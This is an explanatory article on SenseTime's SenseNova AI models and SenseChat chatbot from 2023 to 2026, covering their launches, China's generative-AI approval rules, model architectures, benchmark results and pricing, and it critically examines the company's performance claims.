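# SenseTime's SenseNova models and SenseChat chatbot

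## The 2023 launch of SenseNova and the approval of SenseChat

SenseNova (日日新) is the family of AI models that the Chinese company SenseTime has developed since April 2023, and SenseChat (商量) is the chatbot it launched alongside them. Tang Xiao'ou, a professor of information engineering at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, founded SenseTime in October 2014 with the computer scientist Xu Li and others. The company became known for computer vision, software that recognises faces, objects and scenes in pictures and video, and its customers included police departments and the makers of a selfie app. It listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 30 December 2021. By then the US government had restricted it over allegations about surveillance in Xinjiang, which SenseTime denies.

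A year after the listing, SenseTime's existing business was in trouble. Revenue fell by 19% in 2022, to 3.8 billion yuan, according to Pui's *SenseTime joins chatbot frenzy, as major shareholders say ‘No thanks’*. Sales in the "smart city" division fell by 48.9% and sales to businesses by 25.2%, while two smaller divisions, for consumer devices and cars, grew. SenseTime blamed the pandemic, which had led customers to put off spending and construction. The average wait for payment from customers also rose, from 319 days to 494. Research and development alone cost 4.01 billion yuan, more than the company's revenue. SenseTime needed a new product, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had just suggested one.

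### Some basic terms

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks, such as conversation, translation or programming. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual, though rather crude, measure of a model's size. The model processes and produces text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or one or two Chinese characters. Developers use tokens to measure the amount of training text and the context length, which is how much text a model can take in at once.

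A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Developers often build one by attaching a visual encoder to a language model. The encoder turns an image into rows of numbers that the language model can process much as it processes tokens. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its weights, roughly the same thing as its parameters, for anyone to download and run. A developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. SenseTime first offered SenseNova through an API.

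### The demonstration of 10 April 2023

SenseTime presented SenseNova at its data centre in Lingang, a free-trade zone in Shanghai. Xu Li, SenseTime's chief executive, demonstrated SenseChat live. A month earlier, Baidu had unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a taped demonstration that impressed few people. According to Bloomberg's *China’s SenseTime Unveils Latest Challenger to ChatGPT* (2023), Xu had SenseChat tell a story about a cat catching fish over several exchanges, and then turn a layman's request, in English or Chinese, into working code. Pui reports that Xu also had it write promotional copy for the launch. He then fed 20 photographs of Hong Kong women in the 1980s to SenseMirage, the image generator, which produced new pictures in the same style.

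The launch release listed the rest of the range as SenseAvatar, which makes a talking digital human from a five-minute video of a real person, and two tools for 3D content, SenseSpace for whole scenes and SenseThings for single objects (SenseTime, 2023). SenseTime also showed assistants for programming, health questions and reading PDF files. Companies could use the models through APIs, or pay SenseTime to label their data, train a model on it and run that model.

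The audience saw real software answer real prompts, but SenseTime's staff chose them, and a handful of good answers is very little evidence of how often the software gives bad ones. SenseTime made other claims that day without demonstrating them, such as that automated labelling was nearly a hundred times as efficient as manual work and that its service more than doubled the efficiency of running large models. The release contained no benchmark score for SenseChat.

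It gave no exact size either, only "hundreds of billions of parameters". The Chinese edition of SenseTime's half-year report, *2023中期報告* (2023), describes the same model as having 千亿 parameters, literally a hundred billion, a term Chinese writers often use for the order of magnitude. The English phrase may overstate the model's size, because the plural makes it sound several times larger than the Chinese wording requires.

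Xu Li told Cao and Ren, in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime launches ChatGPT rival SenseNova*, that he expected chatbots in China to develop quickly among business customers before companies serving consumers adopted them. He named e-commerce operators and video-game developers as possible clients, and said SenseTime still had to improve its technology and tune its services to make money from AI. His forecast suited a company that already sold mainly to organisations. SenseTime's share price rose by 10% the day after the launch but closed 0.9% down, as Alibaba, a major shareholder, sold 40 million shares.

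### The July upgrade and the joint models

SenseTime (2023) announced new versions of nearly all its SenseNova models on 7 July at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. SenseMirage 3.0 had grown from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, and SenseSpace 2.0 could map a scene of 100 square kilometres in 38 hours. SenseChat 2.0 came in several sizes, the smaller ones for mobile phones, and SenseTime described uses in banking, hospitals, power-grid inspection and cars. It also wrote that SenseChat 2.0 had "overcome the input length restrictions" of large language models. This cannot be literally true, because the company still gave a maximum context length for its next major version the following year.

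The July announcement omitted the fact that SenseChat 2.0 was based on InternLM, a language model released in June. SenseTime (2023) disclosed this in its interim results that August. InternLM was a joint project, and its technical report, *InternLM* (InternLM Team, 2023), lists Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime first, followed by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The team trained a model of 104 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens, about fifteen tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it to human preferences.

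There was an earlier joint model too. Intern 2.5, a multimodal model of 3 billion parameters, came from SenseTime, the same laboratory and three universities, as reported in China Daily's *SenseTime unveils open-source AI model amid ChatGPT boom* (2023). The division of labour in 2023 looks like this:

| Model | Date | Developer | Stated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseChat 1.0 | April 2023 | SenseTime | "hundreds of billions" |
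| Intern 2.5 | Spring 2023 | SenseTime, Shanghai AI Laboratory, three universities | 3 billion |
| InternLM | June 2023 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime, three universities | 104 billion |
| SenseChat 2.0 | July 2023 | SenseTime, on top of InternLM | several sizes |
| SenseMirage 3.0 | July 2023 | SenseTime | 7 billion |
| InternLM-123B | August 2023 | SenseTime with research institutions | 123 billion |

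Even the first row is a little uncertain, because the launch release presents SenseChat as SenseTime's own work. SenseTime's Chinese half-year report lists SenseChat 1.0 among the results from about 10,000 graphics processors that the company and its research partners had jointly devoted to language models.

SenseTime's *Interim Report 2023* (2023) called InternLM the first Chinese base model to surpass GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. An outside account, The Decoder's *With "InternLM", China enters the race for large language models*, agreed that InternLM beat ChatGPT on Chinese-language tasks but noted that it trailed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. SenseTime claimed that InternLM-123B, which it finished training in August, ranked second in the world across 51 benchmarks with 300,000 questions in total.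 It also said that this model beat GPT-4 on 12 tests, according to Ma (2023), in *SenseTime's large language model service open for registration*. If those 12 tests are among the 51 benchmarks, GPT-4 matched or beat InternLM-123B on most of them.

### How SenseChat got its approval

Until the end of August 2023, only small groups of users could try Chinese chatbots. In the week of SenseTime's April launch, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the rules that would change this. Seven government bodies issued the final rules in July, and they took effect on 15 August.

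The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China (Article 2). They do not cover companies that only research such models or use them internally. Two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, 解 and 赵 (2023), warned in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a model sold to a company that then offers it to its own customers, for instance in a help-desk bot, would probably count as a public service. A test version with enough users might also count. Both points were relevant to SenseTime, which had an API business and a limited trial of SenseChat.

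Article 17 adds two duties for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which clearly include chatbots for the general public. The Measures do not define that phrase, and the lawyers advised reading it broadly, since any service open to unspecified users could qualify.

One of the two duties is the algorithm filing. The company registers in the regulator's online system, then submits details of the algorithm and the product, with a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. By law, the regulator has 30 working days to process the filing, but 解 and 赵 found that requests for corrections extended this to two or three months in practice. SenseChat opened sixteen days after the Measures took effect, so SenseTime had presumably begun the process earlier, under older rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

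The other duty is the security assessment. When the two lawyers wrote, on 22 August, the authorities had issued no detailed rules for assessing generative AI. Based on practice, the lawyers expected a substantial review of the company's organisation and staffing, data security, account management and content moderation. A provider might also have to pass separate assessments run by the police and the industry ministry.

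In practice, the filing requirement worked as a requirement for permission, although the older rules on algorithms let a provider file within ten working days after its service starts. BNN Bloomberg (2023), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the regulator had "green-lit" a handful of firms. *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* (Jiang) describes how the companies dropped the "invite-only" and "beta testing" labels from their chatbots on 31 August. SenseTime told Reuters (2023) that SenseChat was "fully available to serve all users".

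China Daily (2023) named eight organisations in the first group: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yicai's *Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance Among First Eight to Open Public Access to LLMs* lists the laboratory's entry as its Intern model, so the joint work with SenseTime was represented twice, once under each partner's name. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*, however, puts the first group at eleven.

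### What an assessment tests

Detailed criteria for such assessments came only after SenseChat's approval. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the technical document TC260-003 six months later, on 29 February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Neither document records what the regulator asked of SenseTime in the summer of 2023, but they are still the best guide to what such an assessment covers. A SenseTime subsidiary was among the organisations that drafted TC260-003.

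TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) rests on a list of 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", from inciting subversion of state power to spreading false information, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to the rights of individuals, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers every risk, along with two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It then draws samples:

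| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, by keyword or classifier | 10% of all data | at least 98% free of them |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for each method | at least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
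| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The last two rows deliberately set opposing requirements. The questions a model should answer include ones on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by having its chatbot decline everything political, and the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. DW's *China* (2023) had expected the newly opened chatbots to be subject to "extreme censorship" on certain topics, and the later criteria show how a provider would measure its success at such censorship.

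A model passes even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are faulty, and the questions come from a bank that the provider wrote. The provider may also carry out the whole assessment itself, as long as its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance sign the report. If the provider fails some items, the overall conclusion is "partially met".

Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps these numbers with small changes. The 90% minimum for answers is now in the main text, while the sampling methods and the other pass rates have moved to an appendix marked "for reference". The figure of 4,000 items of training data now applies separately to text, images, audio and video. SenseTime is not listed as a drafter this time. The Center for Security and Emerging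 Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they replace their models.

SenseChat's approval is good evidence that SenseTime had completed the paperwork and that the regulator was willing to let the mainland public use the service. It is not evidence that the model was capable, because none of the pass rates in the later documents measures reasoning, programming or general knowledge. It also doesn't support the claim about beating GPT-4 that SenseTime made on the day SenseChat opened. The approval reflects the service only as it was at the time, and under the 2024 document the provider itself organises a new assessment after an important update.

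Approval in 2023 gave SenseTime an early start, but approvals later became common. The regulator announced 48 newly filed services for January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Shanghai's own list of registered services had reached 211 by August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

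### SenseChat after the approval

SenseTime continued to work with Shanghai AI Laboratory, and in January 2024 the two released InternLM2 with the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University. The model could take in up to 300,000 Chinese characters at once, according to *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM* (Liu, 2024). *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) again lists both SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory as authors.

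SenseTime updated SenseChat to version 4 with SenseNova 4.0 in February 2024. Citing the evaluation platform OpenCompass, the company said the new version's overall performance "closely matches that of GPT-4". It also said the model did better than GPT-4 in programming and long texts. It reported a score of 75.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, against 74.4% for GPT-4, a difference of two problems out of 164. According to SenseTime, a medical version, SenseChat-Medical V4, ranked second in two Chinese medical evaluations.

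By April 2024 SenseTime was advertising in Japan. Its *画像認識のトップから生成AIの世界へ* ("From the top of image recognition to the world of generative AI", 2024) describes SenseChat as a language model strong in Chinese, now with "several hundred billion" parameters. It also describes SenseChat-Vision, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, for which SenseTime claimed the best performance in the world.

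## SenseNova V6 and the move to multimodal reasoning

In early 2024 SenseTime had separate models for language (SenseChat) and images (SenseChat-Vision). Over the next year it moved to a single model for text, images and video, SenseNova V6, which it trained to reason at length before answering.

### SenseNova 5.0 and 5.5

SenseTime (2024) launched SenseNova 5.0 on 23 April 2024, with a mixture-of-experts design and a context length of about 200,000, presumably tokens. It reported "over 10TB of token training", much of it on synthetic data (text written by other models). The figure is unclear because terabytes measure storage, not the number of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be about six times what InternLM had in 2023, while ten terabytes of text would be perhaps 2.5 trillion tokens.

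Xu Li divided a model's ability into three tiers: knowledge, reasoning and execution. These presumably refer to what a model knows, what it can work out from that, and what it can then do. The gains SenseTime reported for SenseNova 5.0, in knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, belong mostly to the first two tiers. SenseNova 5.5 followed in July 2024 and is relevant here mainly as the baseline for V6.

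Xu turned to images and video because he thought developers had already used up almost all the text they could gather online, as Cao reported at the V6 launch in *Chinese AI firm SenseTime bets on multimodal models*. SenseTime also had a decade of experience with pictures, which most of its rivals in language models lacked.

### The V6 models

SenseTime (2025) launched V6 on 10 April 2025 and put its size at "over 600 billion parameters". The more exact figure of 620 billion comes from *SenseNova-V6-Pro*, a product page by the API reseller 302.ai, and does not appear in SenseTime's announcement.

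V6 Pro is the general-purpose flagship. V6 Reasoner writes out its intermediate reasoning in a long chain of thought before giving the final answer. V6 Omni is a lighter model for live conversation by voice and camera. For instance, a user can point at a word on a page and have it translated. V6 Turbo, a cheaper version, handles simple questions about pictures and clips.

### How V6 works

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers instead contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses among them. For a token represented as a vector x, the router scores each expert, keeps the few with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights gᵢ that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

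If a layer had 64 experts and used four for each token, each token would use only a sixteenth of the layer's expert parameters. This reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may need other experts and all 600 billion parameters have to stay loaded. SenseTime has not published how many experts V6 has or how many parameters are active for each token, though the active count would be a better guide to running costs than the total.

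SenseTime calls V6 "native" multimodal. A native model learns from text, images and video together, so the same layers learn to process all of them, rather than having a visual encoder added after language training. Developers usually place the encoder's output and the text tokens in one sequence and train the model to predict the text that comes next. SenseTime has not disclosed the mix or total amount of training data, or when in training it introduced images and video.

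To train V6 to reason, SenseTime used "over 200B" (presumably tokens) of multimodal chain-of-thought data, with single chains of up to 64,000 tokens. That is too much for people to write by hand, so several AI agents worked together to generate and verify the chains, which V6 then learned to imitate.

Imitation only teaches a model to produce text that resembles good reasoning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Software can check the answer to a geometry problem but not a description of a photograph, so a developer usually trains a second model to judge the description. SenseTime describes a "hybrid" framework that sorts image-and-text tasks by difficulty and uses several reward models. It has not published the algorithm, the reward models, or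 an experiment showing how much this stage contributed.

### A ten-minute video, from frames to answer

SenseTime claims that V6 can analyse a ten-minute video at the full frame rate, an ability it calls global memory. According to 中国证券报 (2025), Xu Li said this lets the model understand a longer video as a whole, which makes interaction more natural.

One of the reseller's sample questions is why a chemical experiment produced a precipitate, a solid that forms when two solutions react. Suppose a student uploads a ten-minute recording of the experiment and asks this. At 25 frames a second, the recording has 15,000 frames. If the encoder used 256 tokens for each frame, a typical number for one image, the video would take up nearly four million tokens, far more than the model could accept.

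V6 first aligns the pictures, sound, speech and any subtitles in time, so that the moment of pouring is placed next to the teacher's remark about it. It then shortens this sequence in two ways, which SenseTime calls "fine-grained cascading compression" and "content-aware dynamic filtering". Judging by the names, the model appears to merge neighbouring information in stages and drop stretches where little happens, such as a minute of the teacher standing still. About 16,000 tokens remain, roughly one per frame, and they also have to cover the sound.

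The student's question is added to this sequence, and the combined tokens pass through the model's layers and their experts. Before answering, V6 Reasoner might write that the labels read "silver nitrate" and "sodium chloride," that the liquid turned cloudy only after the second was added, and that silver chloride does not dissolve in water.

The compression is the weak point. SenseTime says that it keeps the "key semantics", but has not published how accuracy changes with video length. SenseTime also doesn't explain in its announcement whether the filtering takes the user's question into account. If it doesn't, the model could discard a detail needed for the answer, such as a small label on a bottle.

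The reseller's pages list a context of 32,000 tokens for both V6 Pro and *SenseNova-V6-Reasoner*. That is too short for a 64,000-token chain of thought, at least through that service, though a compressed ten-minute video would take up only half of it.

### SenseTime's own comparisons

At the launch, Xu said V6 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at fact-checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualisation. Cao reported that Xu cited TableBench, a set of questions about tables. TableBench is a reasonable test for a company that sells data analysis to offices, but it is narrow, and GPT-4o was nearly a year old at the time.

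Xu also said that V6 Reasoner beat OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in multimodal reasoning. SenseTime attributed the claim to "independent evaluations" without naming the evaluator in its text. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, about two weeks earlier.

### The May 2025 rankings

SenseTime had better evidence on 28 May, when SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation organisation, released a report on general language ability in which V6 Reasoner scored 62.96. According to SenseTime (2025), this tied it with ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro for first place in China, and V6 Reasoner also had the highest score of any Chinese model on agent tasks. These are rankings among Chinese models, so they don't establish how V6 compared with the leading American models.

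SenseTime announced this as one of "dual firsts". The other was a world ranking on OpenCompass, a platform that Shanghai AI Laboratory runs, and it belonged to V6 Pro rather than V6 Reasoner. Duan, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *VLMEvalKit*, a paper they have updated since, describe the software behind the ranking and list the scores. The average covers eight public tests of questions about images:

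| Test | What it measures | V6 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | V6.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench 1.1 | all-round ability | 88.0 | 88.3 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| MMStar | ability, with less risk of leaked questions | 73.7 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| MMMU | exam questions in many subjects | 70.4 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| MathVista | mathematics with pictures | 76.9 | 80.9 | 82.8 | 81.9 |
| HallusionBench | resistance to illusions and invented details | 67.1 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 65.2 |
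| AI2D | diagrams | 89.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 89.5 |
| OCRBench | reading text in images | 89.5 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 80.7 |
| MM-Vet | open answers | 88.2 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 77.6 |
| Average | | 80.4 | 80.1 | 82.2 | 79.9 |

V6 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.3 points, and each model won four of the eight tests. Gemini was clearly ahead on MMMU and MathVista, the two that depend most on reasoning. V6 Pro made up the difference on tests of reading text and avoiding hallucinations, and above all on MM-Vet, which GPT-4 grades. Without MM-Vet, Gemini's average would be higher than V6 Pro's, 79.6 against 79.3. The ranking therefore supports the claim that V6 Pro was among the best models at understanding images in May 2025, but it hardly supports SenseTime's description of the result as first place in multimodal *reasoning*.

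The organisers also had ties to SenseTime. Shanghai AI Laboratory was its partner on InternLM, and Lin Dahua, SenseTime's co-founder and chief scientist, co-wrote the paper. These ties aren't evidence of favouritism, and others can repeat the tests because the software and questions are public. But public questions can end up in a model's training data.

OpenCompass keeps a second set of questions secret for this reason. In its May 2025 ranking on those questions, reported in 司南's *Seed1.5-VL登顶,国产闭源模型弯道超车*, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL came first with 59.85 points, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no SenseNova model was in the top five. The comparison covered only four Chinese models available through an API, so it may not have included V6.

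### An independent test in Hong Kong

The most useful outside evaluation is the University of Hong Kong's *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which compared 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. Thirty-two could process images. Answering the multimodal questions required both the picture and the text, and topics ranged from logic and everyday scenes to school physics and the meaning of cartoons. Twenty-nine graduate students scored the answers in random order, after practising on three answers for each new type of question.

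V6 in its thinking mode scored 80, tied for eleventh with two other models, and V6 Pro scored 75. GPT-5 in thinking mode led with 91. The Chinese models Doubao 1.5 Pro (85 with thinking, 82 without) and Alibaba's Qwen 3 (81) also scored higher than V6, as did the older GPT-4o (84). Strangely, Gemini 2.5 Pro only tied with V6 Pro, while GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, came second with 90. Gaps of a few points probably mean little, but the result is hard to reconcile with SenseTime's claim at launch to lead China in multimodal reasoning.

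The same researchers also tested models on mathematical olympiad problems, and former members of olympiad training teams marked the answers. V6 with thinking scored 27, a large gain from the long chain of thought over V6 Pro's 8, while GPT-5 scored 48. V6 with thinking came joint ninth, ahead of Doubao and DeepSeek-R1. In *LLM Reasoning*, a separate study of reasoning in Chinese, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) ranked Doubao 1.5 Pro with thinking first and did not name SenseTime among the leaders in their summary.

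None of these tests checks the ten-minute video claim. Duan and colleagues rank models on video, but they tested only a few commercial models because of the expense, and no SenseNova model appears in their top ten.

### Was V6 the cheapest?

SenseTime claimed the lowest training and inference costs in the industry (inference means running a trained model). It didn't disclose how much money, computing time or how many chips training required. It supported the training claim only by saying that its multimodal training had become as efficient as its language training, which can't show how its costs rank against competitors'. A few months earlier, DeepSeek had published the processor hours used to train its V3 model.

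The inference claim is easier to test, because customers pay by the token. The reseller lists these official SenseTime prices, in US dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| V6 Turbo | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| V6 Pro | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| V6 Reasoner | 0.60 | 2.30 |

At these rates the compressed chemistry video would cost about one cent to read, and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens another 2.3 cents. These prices were low compared with those of GPT-4o, which cost $2.50 for input and $10 for output at the time of the launch. But Google charged $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which also accepts images and video, well below even *SenseNova-V6-Turbo*. "Lowest in the industry" was therefore false as a claim about prices. SenseTime might answer that it meant costs, or costs for a given level of quality, but it has published neither.

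### SenseNova V6.5

SenseTime released V6.5 less than four months later, on 27 July 2025. The main change to its reasoning was a chain of thought that mixes text with images. V6 could take images as input but reasoned about them in words, while V6.5 can also produce an image as one of its steps, much as a pupil adds a line to a geometry drawing and reasons from the result. SenseTime (2025) trained the model to imitate a small set of hand-designed examples, then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

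SenseTime also changed the architecture, making the visual encoder much lighter and the main network deeper and narrower, with more layers and fewer units in each. The encoder therefore processes images less on its own, and the main network combines visual and verbal information in its early layers. SenseTime reported that throughput rose by over 20% in pretraining and over 35% in inference, and that reinforcement learning became 40% more efficient.

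SenseTime also reported a threefold improvement in cost-performance, which is much harder to derive from these numbers. A 35% gain in throughput cuts the machine time for each token by about 26%, but a threefold improvement at the same performance would require a cut of about two thirds. SenseTime later described the improvement as over three times the efficiency "while maintaining the same performance". This could be true if a smaller V6.5 model matches a larger V6 one, but the company did not say which models it compared.

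SenseTime was inconsistent about how V6.5's quality compared with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The launch announcement described V6.5 as "on par with" them in one place and "surpassing" them in another, while SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2025* (2025) used "rivalling".

The OpenCompass scores do show progress. V6.5 Pro gained 6.6 points over V6 Pro on MMMU and 5.9 on MathVista, where V6 had trailed Gemini. It ranked first with 82.2 and would still rank first if MM-Vet were excluded. According to SenseTime, SuperCLUE's December report on vision and language also ranked it first in China, with 75.35 points and the highest score for visual reasoning.

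V6.5 Pro did less well on OpenCompass's secret questions. In results up to February 2026, Duan and colleagues rank it fifth with 55.61, eleven points behind Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and also behind three Chinese models. It was near the top at creative tasks such as writing a travel journal from a photograph, but scored only 49 for general perception, against Gemini's 74. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though the comparison may favour it slightly, because OpenCompass (司南) noted in 2025 that earlier Claude and GPT models refused some perception questions that involved identifying people.

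## The open models and office agents of 2026

SenseTime sold access to V6 and V6.5 through an API, but in 2026 it published the weights of many of its new models instead. *Sanctioned Chinese AI Firm SenseTime Releases Image Model Built for Speed* (2026), a press report from April, said the company had fallen out of the leading group of Chinese AI developers.

### How NEO-unify works

A system that both understands and draws pictures usually combines a visual encoder and a language model with a separately trained image generator. The generator typically produces a compressed version of the picture, which another network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), expands into pixels. The encoder learns to preserve meaning and can lose pixel-level detail, while the VAE learns to preserve appearance. The system therefore represents the same picture in two incompatible ways.

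V6.5 already had a much lighter encoder than V6. NEO-unify, which SenseTime introduced in March 2026, removes both the encoder and the VAE. *SenseNova-U1* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Two small convolutional layers (filters that slide across the picture) turn each patch of 32 × 32 pixels into one token, so a 2048 × 2048 picture becomes 4,096 tokens. Each patch contains 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. In the 8B model, a token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which in principle leaves room for every pixel. Tokens in the other version, A3B, have only 2,048 numbers, so that model has to compress each patch.

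Image and text tokens then form one sequence. Each text token can draw only on the tokens before it, as in an ordinary language model, while all the patches of one image can draw on each other. The model has two full sets of parameters, one for text and finished images and one for the image it is generating. Tokens handled by the two sets exchange information in the attention step, so the unfinished image can draw on the prompt at every layer. Each set has 8.2 billion parameters, so the "8B" model has about 16.4 billion in total.

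To draw, the model gradually turns random noise into a picture. In training it receives mixtures of the two:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε

Here x is a real image, ε is random noise, σ is a noise scale that grows with the size of the image, and t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). The model predicts the clean image x̂ from the mixture z. The direction to move in is (x̂ − z)/(1 − t), the remaining difference divided by the remaining time. If a user asks for a poster for a night market, the software starts with 4,096 patches of noise, moves them a short way in the predicted direction, computes a new prediction and repeats. This originally took 100 runs of the network. SenseTime reduced it to eight by training a faster copy to produce the kind of images the original makes.

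U1 starts from NEO, an earlier model that SenseTime and university researchers built on Qwen3, a language model from SenseTime's rival Alibaba. SenseTime calls U1's design "native", although it did not train the model from scratch.

### What the design gains and loses

The NEO paper has the cleanest test of removing the encoder. Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Words*, compared NEO with a conventional model that they built from the same Qwen3-8B and a ready-made visual encoder. These are six of the 13 results:

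| Test | NEO | With an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (exam questions) | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HallusionBench (invented details) | 46.4 | 51.4 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 88.6 | 92.1 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 77.7 | 85.3 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 60.9 | 75.0 |

NEO won four of the 13 tests, each by less than a point. The conventional model won the other nine, with its largest leads on infographics and reading text. One would expect the opposite if direct access to pixels helped with small print. But the comparison was uneven, because the conventional model's encoder had already been trained on over six billion image-text pairs, while NEO's pretraining used 345 million. The researchers blame their training data for the weak results.

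U1's results fit that explanation. After much more training, the 8B model scored 82.5 on InfoVQA, compared with 86.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has an encoder and the same underlying language model. The two scored almost the same on OCRBench. Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5-9B is still better overall. It beat U1 on 11 of the 17 image-understanding tests in *SenseNova-U1*, although U1 scored higher on all four tests of spatial reasoning.

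SenseTime also describes the way images enter the model as "near-lossless", which is generous. In a reconstruction test, a 2B version of NEO-unify matched the VAE of FLUX.1, a well-known image generator, on average pixel error. It preserved local structure less well, with a similarity score (SSIM) of 0.85 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect. That is still a good result, since each cell in its grid covers 16 times the area of a cell in FLUX.1's. A more visible flaw is a faint grid that can appear across the picture because the final layers compute each patch separately. SenseTime froze some of these layers during reinforcement learning to limit this.

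A single model can reason in words before it draws. Doing so raised the 8B model's score from 0.69 to 0.78 on WISE, which tests whether pictures reflect knowledge of science and culture. It also raised the score of Bagel, an open ByteDance model that keeps both an encoder and a VAE, from 0.49 to 0.70, so the benefit doesn't require removing the encoder.

A follow-up with the same main title, *From Pixels to Words* (2026), extends the encoder-free design to video and sets of images. It reports that the extended design "largely narrows the gap" to conventional models.

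### From U1 to U1.6

SenseTime released U1 on 28 April 2026. TestingCatalog's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 models on HuggingFace* (2026) lists both versions as available that day, but SenseNova (2026), SenseTime's model team, gives 10 May as the release date for the A3B weights.

U1 was best at images with a lot of text, such as posters and infographics. On the hard half of BizGenEval, a test of commercial graphics, the 8B model averaged 39.7 in SenseTime's own comparison. The best open model from another developer, Emu3.5, scored 13.2, while Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 76.7 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 82.1. U1 scored 61.6 for layout but 3.5 for knowledge, where Nano Banana Pro scored 82.6. U1's infographics may well be tidy but contain wrong facts, so users would do better to supply the facts in the prompt.

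Editing existing pictures was another weakness, which SenseTime attributed mainly to its training data. On 3 August, SenseTime released a preview of the next version, U1.5 Lite, which scored higher on two editing tests, according to 钟 (2026) in *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview*. The ImgEdit score rose from 3.90 to 4.37, still below the 4.51 of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, and the GEdit score rose from 7.47 to 8.17, above that model's 7.88. The score on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of image generation, rose from 47.14 to 55.20, but the new score was achieved with a tool that first expands the user's prompt, so the gain may not come entirely from the model.

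U1.5 Lite can produce 4K images. A user can also use a box to mark the area to change or supply several reference pictures, according to TechNode's *SenseTime open sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026).

The flagship, U1 Pro, followed in September and generates images of up to 8K. SenseTime offers it through its API and its Raccoon app, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases SenseNova U1 Pro image model with up to 8K output* (2026). 江's *商汤开源生图新模型！8B参数拍大片、做设计，还会自我纠错* (2026) reports that U1 Pro ranks first among Chinese models on two leaderboards of Design Arena, a site where users vote between competing designs. This is the series' best outside result and better evidence than a company's own test, but it applies to the hosted model, not the ones people can download, and it doesn't show how U1 Pro ranks against American models.

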